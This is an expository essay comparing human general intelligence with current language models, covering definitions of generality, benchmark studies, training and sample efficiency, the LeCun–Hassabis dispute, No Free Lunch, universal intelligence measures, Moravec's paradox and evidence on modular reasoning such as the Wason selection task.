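# Human General Intelligence and Current AI Systems: Breadth, Training and Sample Efficiency

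## What is being compared and what "general" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, and most arguments about whether such a system exists use people as the standard. Yet one person is competent at only a few skilled jobs. A surgeon would need years of training to fly an airliner or draft a merger contract. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer examination questions in all three fields. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that leading models have passed every step of the United States medical licensing examination without special medical training, and have scored near the 90th percentile of human candidates on the Uniform Bar Examination. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues,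 2026) notes that researchers have also mostly tested models in aviation with knowledge questions, which do not require the model to operate anything.

Yuan and colleagues had twelve models carry out emergency procedures for two light aircraft in a simulated cockpit. The models read instruments and set switches but left the flying to a human pilot. A run counted as a success only if the model met every goal and broke no safety rule. The weakest model succeeded in 12% of runs and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 72.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 53% of the tasks. The researchers supplied no handbook or checklist, which makes the test harsher than a real cockpit, and in two thirds of the failed runs the model achieved the critical outcome but missed another required step. Even so, answering questions about a procedure and carrying it out are different abilities in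 this test.

Work that depends on remembering last week is harder still for AI systems. A new clerk learns within days which form the office uses, and will probably notice when the form changes. Developers try to give AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) something similar by storing notes and past conversations for them. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed the tools without announcement. Agents with stored experience then failed on most tasks, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated their earlier commands even where the tool's definition showed the change. Stored experience did help when the documentation was incomplete. But *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) calls continual learning, or lasting improvement on the job, a key challenge for current agents.

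It is not obvious whether "general" better describes a surgeon, who has one profession but could learn another, or a model that has examination knowledge of many professions but struggles to learn the routine of a single office.

### Three senses of "general"

How general a system is depends on what "general" means. Performance breadth is the range of tasks a system can do well now, without further training. Learning breadth is the range of tasks it can learn to do well, given realistic time and data. Universal generality is the ability to do well, or to learn, across all computable tasks, meaning every task that some computer program could in principle carry out.

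*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes performance from learning with two questions, "can it do X" and "can it learn to do X". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort published definitions of AGI by the same distinction. They also sort them by scope, which may be anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the important part of either.

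Performance breadth has a fairly exact form. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines the generality of a model $M$ as its expected performance over a task environment $Q$:

$$G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, put on a common scale, and $Q$ sets which tasks count and how heavily. The result depends mostly on the choice of $Q$. Suppose $Q$ consists of three equally weighted written examinations, in medicine, aviation and law. The surgeon scores close to 1 on the first and 0 on the others, so her generality is about a third, while the model's is close to 1. Now let $Q$ consist of removing an appendix, landing an airliner and closing a merger. The surgeon still gets about a third, but a language model with no robotic hands gets 0 on the appendix and an uncertain amount on the rest. These scores are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend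 on them.

Licensing boards use examinations as a substitute for observing the work itself, and for people this works tolerably well. But Melanie Mitchell, a researcher in AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that tests designed for people rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. She adds that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, whereas AI systems do very well on some problems and fail on others that look just as easy to a person. An average such as $G(M)$ hides this unevenness, because a system that is mediocre at every task can have the same score as one that is excellent at half the tasks and useless at the rest.

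The surgeon does much better on learning breadth. She could have qualified as a pilot or a lawyer, and with enough years she still might. The model's result depends on what counts as learning. Its range is wide if its developer may retrain it on new data, but looks a good deal smaller if it has to learn as the clerk does, during ordinary use. Both the surgeon and the model fall short of universal generality, at least in practice, since with finite time and memory people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", as Goldfeder and colleagues put it.

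Generality in all these senses is distinct from level of performance. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, illustrates this with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything in words. Much talk of AGI now conflates generality with level of performance.

### One person, all people, or what people could become

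A second ambiguity is whether generality belongs to an individual or to the human population. Humans collectively can do surgery, fly aircraft and draft contracts, but hardly any individual can do all three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) makes a common shift between the two senses: it calls our intelligence general because it lets us cook, argue and do mathematics, then observes that very few humans are equally good at everything. It also describes AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task "that a human can", which could mean any task a typical human can do or any task at least one human can do, a much higher bar.

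Goldfeder and colleagues separate two claims that people often merge. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. This second claim concerns the species' potential, which differs from what the population can do now. The population's performance breadth is the sum of everyone's current skills, and it depends on the division of labour, schools and written records. The species' potential includes skills that nobody has yet acquired because the jobs that need them don't exist. A surgeon is evidence for this potential because she might have trained for another occupation, though she could not realistically have learned them all in one lifetime.

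The AI side has the same problem. "AI" might mean one model, a model with its harness (the software that supplies its tools and memory), or all AI systems together, including specialised ones that only predict protein shapes. It makes little sense to draw conclusions about generality by comparing the best result from any AI system with one professional's, or a single chatbot with all of humanity. Some scholars whom Mitchell discusses in The Yale Review reject any comparison with an individual. They see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, that gives access to the knowledge many people have accumulated. If they are right, the model's breadth in examinations reflects the breadth of the population that wrote its training text.

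### How a language model learns, and what that resembles

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the network text from web pages, books and transcripts. The text is split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. For each stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A separate program then works out how the weights contributed to the error and adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens teaches the network grammar and many facts.

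Developers then train the model further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In RL, the model makes attempts and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from an automatic check, as with a mathematics problem, or from the preferences of workers who compared several replies.

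After this the weights normally stay fixed, but the model can still do a new task by using examples or instructions in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an early case to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). A model given a list of house sizes and prices continued the pattern and so performed a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

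Pretraining can be compared to human evolution or childhood, fine-tuning and RL to schooling, and the current input to working memory. Each comparison has some merit but is open to dispute.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), because it produces a starting point with a lot already built in. Patel objected that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but answered that pretraining also builds the internal machinery that later makes in-context learning possible. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue that natural selection more closely resembles the way laboratories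 have tried enormous numbers of models and kept the designs that scored best than it resembles the training of any one model. If so, pretraining corresponds to learning within a lifetime.

Pretraining differs from a human childhood, however. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, 2023) compares 48 copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, trained from scratch, with 54 children aged 18 months to six years. Some stages of learning came in the same order in both groups and others did not, and the models began to improve on the late-learned skills from the first training steps. This result may not hold for GPT-2's successors. Mitchell objects more broadly that children seek out information and intervene in the world, whereas a network in pretraining predicts whatever text comes next.

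Schooling is an even looser match. Karpathy doubts that people use much reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks, as opposed to motor skills such as throwing a ball. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead likens fine-tuning to memory consolidation during sleep, and pretraining to slow learning in the cortex.

Karpathy's comparison of a model's current input to working memory rests on a real contrast. He says that what a model has in its weights is like a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, while the text in its current input is directly available. Patel roughly estimated the difference for Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each training token, while each token of current input gets 320 kilobytes of temporary storage. But human working memory holds between three and ten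 meaningful items, while a model's input can run to a million tokens. *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) cites the human limit as a radical difference from language models. Amodei places in-context learning between human short-term and long-term learning, and pretraining and RL between human learning and evolution. He thinks the human and model stages lie along the same spectrum but not at the same points, which seems about right.

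A model's apparent sample efficiency relative to a human depends on whether pretraining is matched to evolution or to childhood. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, its trillions of tokens are equivalent to what a person inherits, and a fair comparison with a human trainee starts after pretraining. If it corresponds to childhood, the model has needed vastly more words than any child hears, which counts against it as a learner.

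### Sample efficiency, prior and transfer

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a specified level on a specified task, given what it already knows. If two people take up the same card game and one plays competently after ten hands while the other needs a hundred, the first is more sample-efficient at that game. The first may have learned faster because of years spent playing similar games.

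Those years are part of her prior, which is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data from it, whether inherited or learned earlier. A newborn zebra that runs within minutes has an inherited prior for running. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), evolution gives a child the ability to acquire a language but not knowledge of any particular one. The researchers tried to build something comparable by training a network only on artificial sequences, with a new made-up "language" each time. They then gave it real text as input while keeping its weights fixed. Its uncertainty about the next byte fell from eight bits, which is equivalent to blind guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes, depending on the language. A prior for learning language can therefore exist without knowledge of any particular language. Every learner has some prior, so none can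 serve as a neutral baseline. Chemla and Nefdt point out that any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner without preferences among them could only repeat what it had seen.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. Near transfer occurs between similar tasks, as when knowing Spanish helps someone learn Italian. Far transfer occurs between dissimilar tasks, as it would if chess lessons improved a child's arithmetic. The distinction matters for people as much as for AI models. For example, anyone who expects a surgeon's skill to carry over to flying a plane is assuming far transfer.

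### What people conclude

People draw three conclusions from this. One is that humans are narrow too. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, hold that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that the argument confuses general with universal intelligence. Another is that AI is already general enough. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego point out that no individual can do everything. Chen's summary, quoted by Erika Johnson in the university's account of their work, is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". On this parity argument, a limit that does not disqualify people should not disqualify a machine. The third is that AI lacks whatever makes people general. Joscha Bach, a veteran of AGI research,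 told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), that success on benchmarks does not in itself entail general intelligence. These positions overlap in places. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure AI by how fast it acquires new skills, which is close to Bach's complaint, while Chen and his colleagues count "instant learning" among the commercial demands that nobody makes of an individual person.

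## Whether any learner can be good at every possible task

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis began in December 2025 with a podcast episode, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said there that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", since people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he added. He had already given this reason for disliking the term AGI in a Paris talk in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes.

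Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's abstract computer.

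Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues then replied in print, denying that they had confused the two terms. They hold that people can neither act intelligently in every computable environment (universal intelligence) nor adapt to any computable task given the resources (general intelligence in Hassabis's sense). In their view, appealing to what an idealised brain could compute is "missing the point", because actual brains are limited.

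Both sides accept that a finite brain specialises, but they disagree about whether "general" should describe what a learner could do with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has.

### Counting the tasks

LeCun set out the arithmetical part of his case in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He assumes that the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off, and that a visual task is a yes/no question about the resulting pattern. He then compares the number of such tasks with the number a brain could do.

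Two fibres can form four patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a task assigns a yes or a no to each. Specifying a task therefore takes four bits, and there are $2^4 = 16$ different tasks. Each extra fibre doubles the number of patterns, so $n$ fibres can form $2^n$ patterns. An arbitrary task then takes $2^n$ bits to specify, and there are $2^{2^n}$ tasks in all.

| Inputs | Bits to specify an arbitrary yes/no task | Storage of about that size |
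|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 characters of plain text |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 134 megabytes |
| 43 | 8.8 × 10¹² | just over half the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | some 7 bits at every synapse of a human brain |
| 265 | 5.9 × 10⁷⁹ | one bit on most of the atoms in the observable universe |

The brain figure assumes roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse stores about seven bits, one arbitrary task with 50 inputs would fill the whole brain. That is a crude estimate, but a hundredfold error in it would move the limit by fewer than seven inputs. LeCun's million fibres would require $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits, a number with about 301,000 digits. (In the interview he gives this as the number of tasks. The number of tasks is actually 2 raised to that power, so the slip understates his case.)

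So people, like every physical machine, can do only a vanishingly small share of all possible tasks. Of all the tasks with 100 inputs, a brain with this much storage could hold at most one in $2^x$, where $x$ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. For the trillion-parameter model, $x$ is the same to fifteen digits. We therefore can't use the counting argument to tell whether people are more or less specialised than AI systems.

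The missing tasks are also probably not much of a loss. Nearly all of them are random tables of yeses and noes, and the only way to do one is to memorise the table. LeCun replies that we can't imagine the tasks that lie outside our comprehension. He compares them to heat. We know the pressure and temperature of a gas and lump together everything we don't know about its molecules as entropy, though their motion may have structure that we are "not wired to perceive". If it does, that would be a real blind spot. But physicists used instruments and mathematics to learn about molecules they couldn't see, so a limit on perception isn't necessarily a limit on learning.

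A thought experiment in the same interview makes a better case for specialisation than the count of functions, because it can distinguish one learner from another. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the million fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mostly connects cells that deal with neighbouring points, and neighbouring points would now arrive far apart. Unlike a random table, this task has a compact description, since the new order of the fibres takes only about 18.5 million bits to write down and the rest is ordinary vision. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer has no built-in information about which inputs are neighbours, so it would learn the scrambled images just as well as the originals. It would also need more examples of normal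 images than a network designed for vision. If LeCun is right about the child, human vision depends on a prior that suits the actual world and fails in a scrambled one.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They paraphrase it as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem itself is odder than that. It concerns an algorithm that searches for a good value of an unknown function $f$ by trying one point after another. The function assigns to each point of a finite set one of finitely many values, and the algorithm never tries the same point twice. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any number of trials $m$,

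$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $d_m^y$ is the sequence of $m$ values that the algorithm finds, $P$ is the probability of finding that sequence, and the sum runs over every possible function $f$. Across all functions, a given sequence of values turns up equally often whichever algorithm is used, so any score that depends only on those values has the same average for every algorithm. An algorithm that moves towards high values does no better on average than one that moves away from them.

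An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them, and the aim is to find a 1 within two tries. One searcher always opens box 1 and then box 2. Another opens box 2 first, then box 3 if she found a 1 or box 1 if she found a 0. Across the eight fillings, each searcher gets each of the four possible results (0 then 0, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, and 1 then 1) twice. Both therefore find a 1 in six of the eight cases, and no plan can do better.

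Learning from labelled examples runs into the same difficulty. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes Wolpert's 1996 theorem that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all yes/no classification problems. In the box example, someone who has seen the contents of boxes 1 and 2 has to guess box 3. Whatever she saw, two fillings are still possible, one with a 0 in box 3 and one with a 1, so what she saw doesn't help her guess.

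It is worthless because we assumed that all eight fillings count equally. Suppose that whoever fills the boxes never puts a 0 to the right of a 1. Only four fillings remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who starts with box 3 now finds a 1 on the first try in three of the four cases, while one who starts with box 1 does so in only one. So a single regularity in the world can make one strategy three times as good as another.

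Another version of the result does not use the uniform average. Goldblum and colleagues credit Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David with proving that for every learner there is some task on which it very probably does badly while another learner does perfectly. This rules out a learner that is good at everything. The proof leaves open whether anyone will ever encounter the task that a given learner does badly on.

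### Why real problems are easier than possible ones

The usual reply to No Free Lunch is that real-world problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this reply in 2017 to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had used the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. The reply is a claim about the world that needs evidence, and Goldblum and colleagues tried to measure how far it is true.

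Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. At most about one random string in 524,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A uniform average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. On this basis, Goldblum and colleagues prove their own No Free Lunch theorem: if the labels are random, then with enough data no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

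Real data were very different. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables of data and two standard image collections. For most of the tables, the result was far smaller than a direct listing of the labels. For the images, they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, even though nothing in these tables corresponds to neighbouring points in an image, and the mathematical guarantees computed from the networks' simplicity accounted for most of their accuracy. Even untrained language models, with random weights, favoured simpler continuations of a sequence.

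This is good evidence that one learner can do well in unrelated fields because data in those fields tends to have simple structure. It is weaker evidence that the learner will be the best in any of them. A vision network that does well on airline-delay data may still do worse than a method designed for tabular data. People also collected these datasets because they expected to find something in them, so the sample may leave out the tasks that we can't apprehend. This selection effect favors LeCun's argument, but to use it he would need examples of tasks that have simple structure and that people still can't learn. The random functions in his count don't have simple structure.

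Shared structure also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would follow if every task needed separate effort, but when many tasks share a regularity, a system can learn it once and use it for all of them. The argument is stronger for a finite list of demanding tasks that have little in common, which is closer to the problem that specialists solve.

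### Weighting environments by simplicity

If a uniform average makes all learners equal, some other average might rank them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and the measure is the source of the "universal intelligence" that Hassabis accused LeCun of mixing up with the general kind. It starts from an informal definition, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

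$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, which is at most 1. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

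The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every additional bit in the program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Failing in the simpler one lowers an agent's score as much as failing in about a million of the others. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle that favors the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, an answer that would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

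With this weighting, learners no longer tie. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure also ranks simple adaptive agents sensibly. The score depends on learning as well as skill, since the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in. Goldfeder and colleagues object that strong ability in every computable environment would take infinite resources. This is true of the top of the scale, but the measure also scores weaker agents and can be useful for comparing them.

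A more serious problem with using this score to compare people with AI systems is that nobody can compute it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that no program can work out $K(\mu)$ in every case, because doing so would require deciding which programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no general method can decide this. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing $K$ with a related quantity for this reason.

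The length of a program also depends on the language in which it is written. According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, changing the language alters every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many theoretical purposes. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight a millionfold. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that, with a suitable choice of language, an agent's performance in any single environment can determine its entire score to any desired accuracy. For example, if a language described noughts and crosses in one bit and everything else in hundreds, a perfect player of noughts and crosses would score close to the maximum. More natural languages avoid this problem, but they still favour environments with short programs over those in which people live. A hospital ward would take an enormous program to simulate, so competence on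 one would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

### What a Turing machine can and cannot learn

Hassabis's defence rests on the idea of a Turing machine and doesn't depend on any weighting. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right program on its tape. A person with unlimited paper could follow such rules by hand. Goldfeder and colleagues say it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately universal, but the claim seems safe for a person with unlimited paper.

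Universality is also very easy to achieve. A home computer from the 1980s would be universal if it had unlimited storage, but it would learn nothing unless someone wrote a learning program for it. Hassabis claims that the architecture could *learn* anything computable. Learning requires finding the right program from examples, which is much harder than running a program that somebody else supplies.

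No computable learner can be good at literally every possible task, however much time, memory and data it has. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable. For example, if the predictor starts by guessing 0 and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple alternating pattern. A better predictor would get that sequence right but fail on a different one. If brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis holds, there are sequences of this kind that each of them can't learn.

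In practice this matters little for a sophisticated learner. A program that generates the sequence that defeats it must contain something equivalent to the learner itself, so for a brain the program would be extremely long and its weight in Legg and Hutter's sum would be negligible. The time learning takes is a larger problem for Hassabis. One way to learn almost anything simple is to try every possible program, shortest first, until one fits the data. There are about 10¹⁵ programs of 50 bits, and a machine that tested a million a second would need some 36 years to test them all. At 60 bits it would need more than 36,000 years. "Given enough time" covers both of these cases and also the person who sees the pattern at once. The person is faster because of their prior, which determines where a learner looks first, and universality in Turing's sense doesn't specify a prior.

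In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes people as universal explainers, who can in principle come to understand anything that can be explained by guessing at explanations and criticising them. In his view, limits of memory and speed don't count against this, because people can extend both with paper and computers. If he is right, the blind spots that LeCun describes are temporary, and the story of the gas molecules is typical.

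The history of science gives this some support. People have worked out how stars burn and what atoms contain, and Hassabis points to chess, science and the 747 as inventions of a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. But a record of successes can't show that people can understand everything, since an explanation that no human could grasp would not appear in it. Deutsch's argument is also about what people could understand given unlimited time. A surgeon who could master any subject in ten thousand years is a universal explainer in his sense, but in an ordinary lifetime she would still have to choose which one or two professions to learn. His view would put people in a different class from any AI system that can't produce new explanations, but a proof that a particular system can run any program doesn't show whether it can produce them.

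## Whether evolution made human intelligence narrow

A person with unlimited time and paper might learn almost anything, but nobody has either. Goldfeder and colleagues rest much of their case on biology, and their argument about actual people has four steps:

1. Natural selection tuned human abilities to the tasks on which survival in the physical world depended.
2. People adapt very well to tasks of that kind, but can't reach a high level in many others.
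3. People can't perceive what they are unable to do, so they seem general to themselves.
4. Human intelligence is therefore not general in any meaningful way.

The first step is a safe account of where our abilities came from. The second doesn't follow from it without further argument, because something that evolved for one purpose can serve others. Fingers, for example, evolved long before pianos but can play them. The third step explains how people could overlook a narrow range if they had one, but it can't show that they have one, because people with no blind spots would also report seeing none. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether what humans can learn really stays close to the tasks of survival.

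### Magnus Carlsen and the chess computer

The main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. The best programs beat him easily, and Goldfeder and colleagues add that writing such a program is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

This shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, not that people can't learn chess. Carlsen is about the best evidence that they can. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games. A beginner may rate below 1,000. Carlsen's rating peaked at 2,882 in 2014, and the best programs rate about 3,600 on separate lists that match the human scale only roughly. So Carlsen gained some 1,900 points by learning, and the best programs are about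 700 points above his peak.

LeCun explains the gap, according to The Decoder, by saying that people lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. That would handicap them on any task that rewards a large search, whether or not it resembles anything our ancestors did. Similarly, almost nobody can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but anyone who knows long multiplication can do it with a pencil.

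Humans can also lose to a machine or an animal at a task that mattered in their evolution. Finding the way home surely mattered to our ancestors, yet desert ants are very good at it. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, describe how the ants wander far over ground that often has no landmarks, then go home in a straight line by combining the distances and directions they have travelled.

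Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals use but people can't do at a high level. Some blind people, though, navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2021, Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues at Durham University trained 12 blind and 14 sighted volunteers for ten weeks, and both groups learned to use clicks to judge the size and orientation of objects. People seem to be able to learn echolocation, but to have a low ceiling compared with bats, which can use it to catch moths in flight.

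### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could already do well on intelligence tests and at draughts, but that the perception and movement of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement, while abstract thought is so recent that we shouldn't expect the brain to do it efficiently. According to The Decoder, LeCun similarly argues that computers mastered physics and calculus decades ago, but robots still lack the abilities of a cat. Goldfeder and colleagues believe that this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, clearly illustrates that our generality is an illusion.

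Moravec's paradox is good evidence that the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Assuming that a computer can clear a table because it can do calculus is the mistake Moravec warned about.

It is much weaker evidence about what people can learn. The list of things that people find hard includes chess and calculus because people invented them and learned to do them despite the difficulty. The list of tasks that are hard for computers depends on programming methods, so it has changed since 1988, while human biology has hardly changed. Walking is also easy partly because of practice that nobody remembers. Karen Adolph and colleagues reported in 2012 that toddlers aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during play.

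### Minds made of modules

Specialisation would be more of a limit if the mind consisted of separate devices, each restricted to one kind of problem. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out criteria for such devices, which he called modules. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes a module in Fodor's sense as handling one kind of input and working fast, whether we want it to or not. Its outputs are simple, and the rest of the mind has little access to its workings. It develops reliably without teaching, has a fixed basis in the brain and, most importantly, is unaffected by what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the standard example of this last property. Two equal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards, still look unequal after we have measured them.

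Fodor was referring to the senses and language. *Darwin in Mind* notes that he did not consider the central systems, which handle thought and problem-solving, to be modular. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who led the evolutionary psychology group at Santa Barbara, went much further. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, they compare the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". They argue that a purely general problem-solver would have to consider every conceivable action. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion possible plans, and an animal that stopped to compare them all would starve. A mechanism built for one recurring problem can ignore nearly all of those plans.

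Cosmides and Tooby credit people with both dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, and improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. They think a mind with more specialised programs can solve a broader range of problems, and they don't conclude that people are narrow, so their work supports Goldfeder and colleagues less than it might seem to. They suggest that improvisation may have evolved by bundling many such programs together, with extra machinery to control how temporary, local information interacts with them. This suggestion is only a sketch, and they call it a profound puzzle how this is possible.

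### The Wason selection task

The best-known evidence for a reasoning module comes from a card puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that 5 of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right, and nearly half chose A and 4.

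Putting the rule in everyday terms doesn't necessarily help. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) report in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* that only 5–30% of people answer correctly when the rule describes a fact, even one about their own breakfast. When the rule states a bargain, and breaking it means taking a benefit without meeting the condition, 65–80% answer correctly. People do as well with unfamiliar bargains, such as cassava root in return for a facial tattoo. Cosmides and colleagues report the same pattern in every culture where it has been tested, including the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, and that children can detect cheats by age three or four.

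Under the rule "If you pay, you get a ticket", only someone who paid and got no ticket would break the rule, so formal logic requires checking those who paid and those who have no ticket. Catching cheats requires checking those who have a ticket and those who didn't pay. When rules put the payment first like this, participants chose the cards that would reveal cheats and got the logic wrong, which suggests that bargains don't simply make people more logical.

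The main rival explanation is that people have general rules for reasoning about permission, which cover bargains along with safety rules, etiquette and office regulations. Cosmides and colleagues tested this with the laws of an imaginary tribe. Each law required people to tie red volcanic rock around the ankle before doing something, and 25 undergraduates saw each version. Twenty chose the right cards when the law was about going out at night, 13 when it was about staying at home, and 11 when it was about taking out the rubbish. All three are permission rules, but only going out is much of a benefit to a student. In a parallel study, 18 of 25 succeeded with the rubbish rule after reading that the rock protected people from a hazard, a result the researchers attribute to a separate mechanism for precautions.

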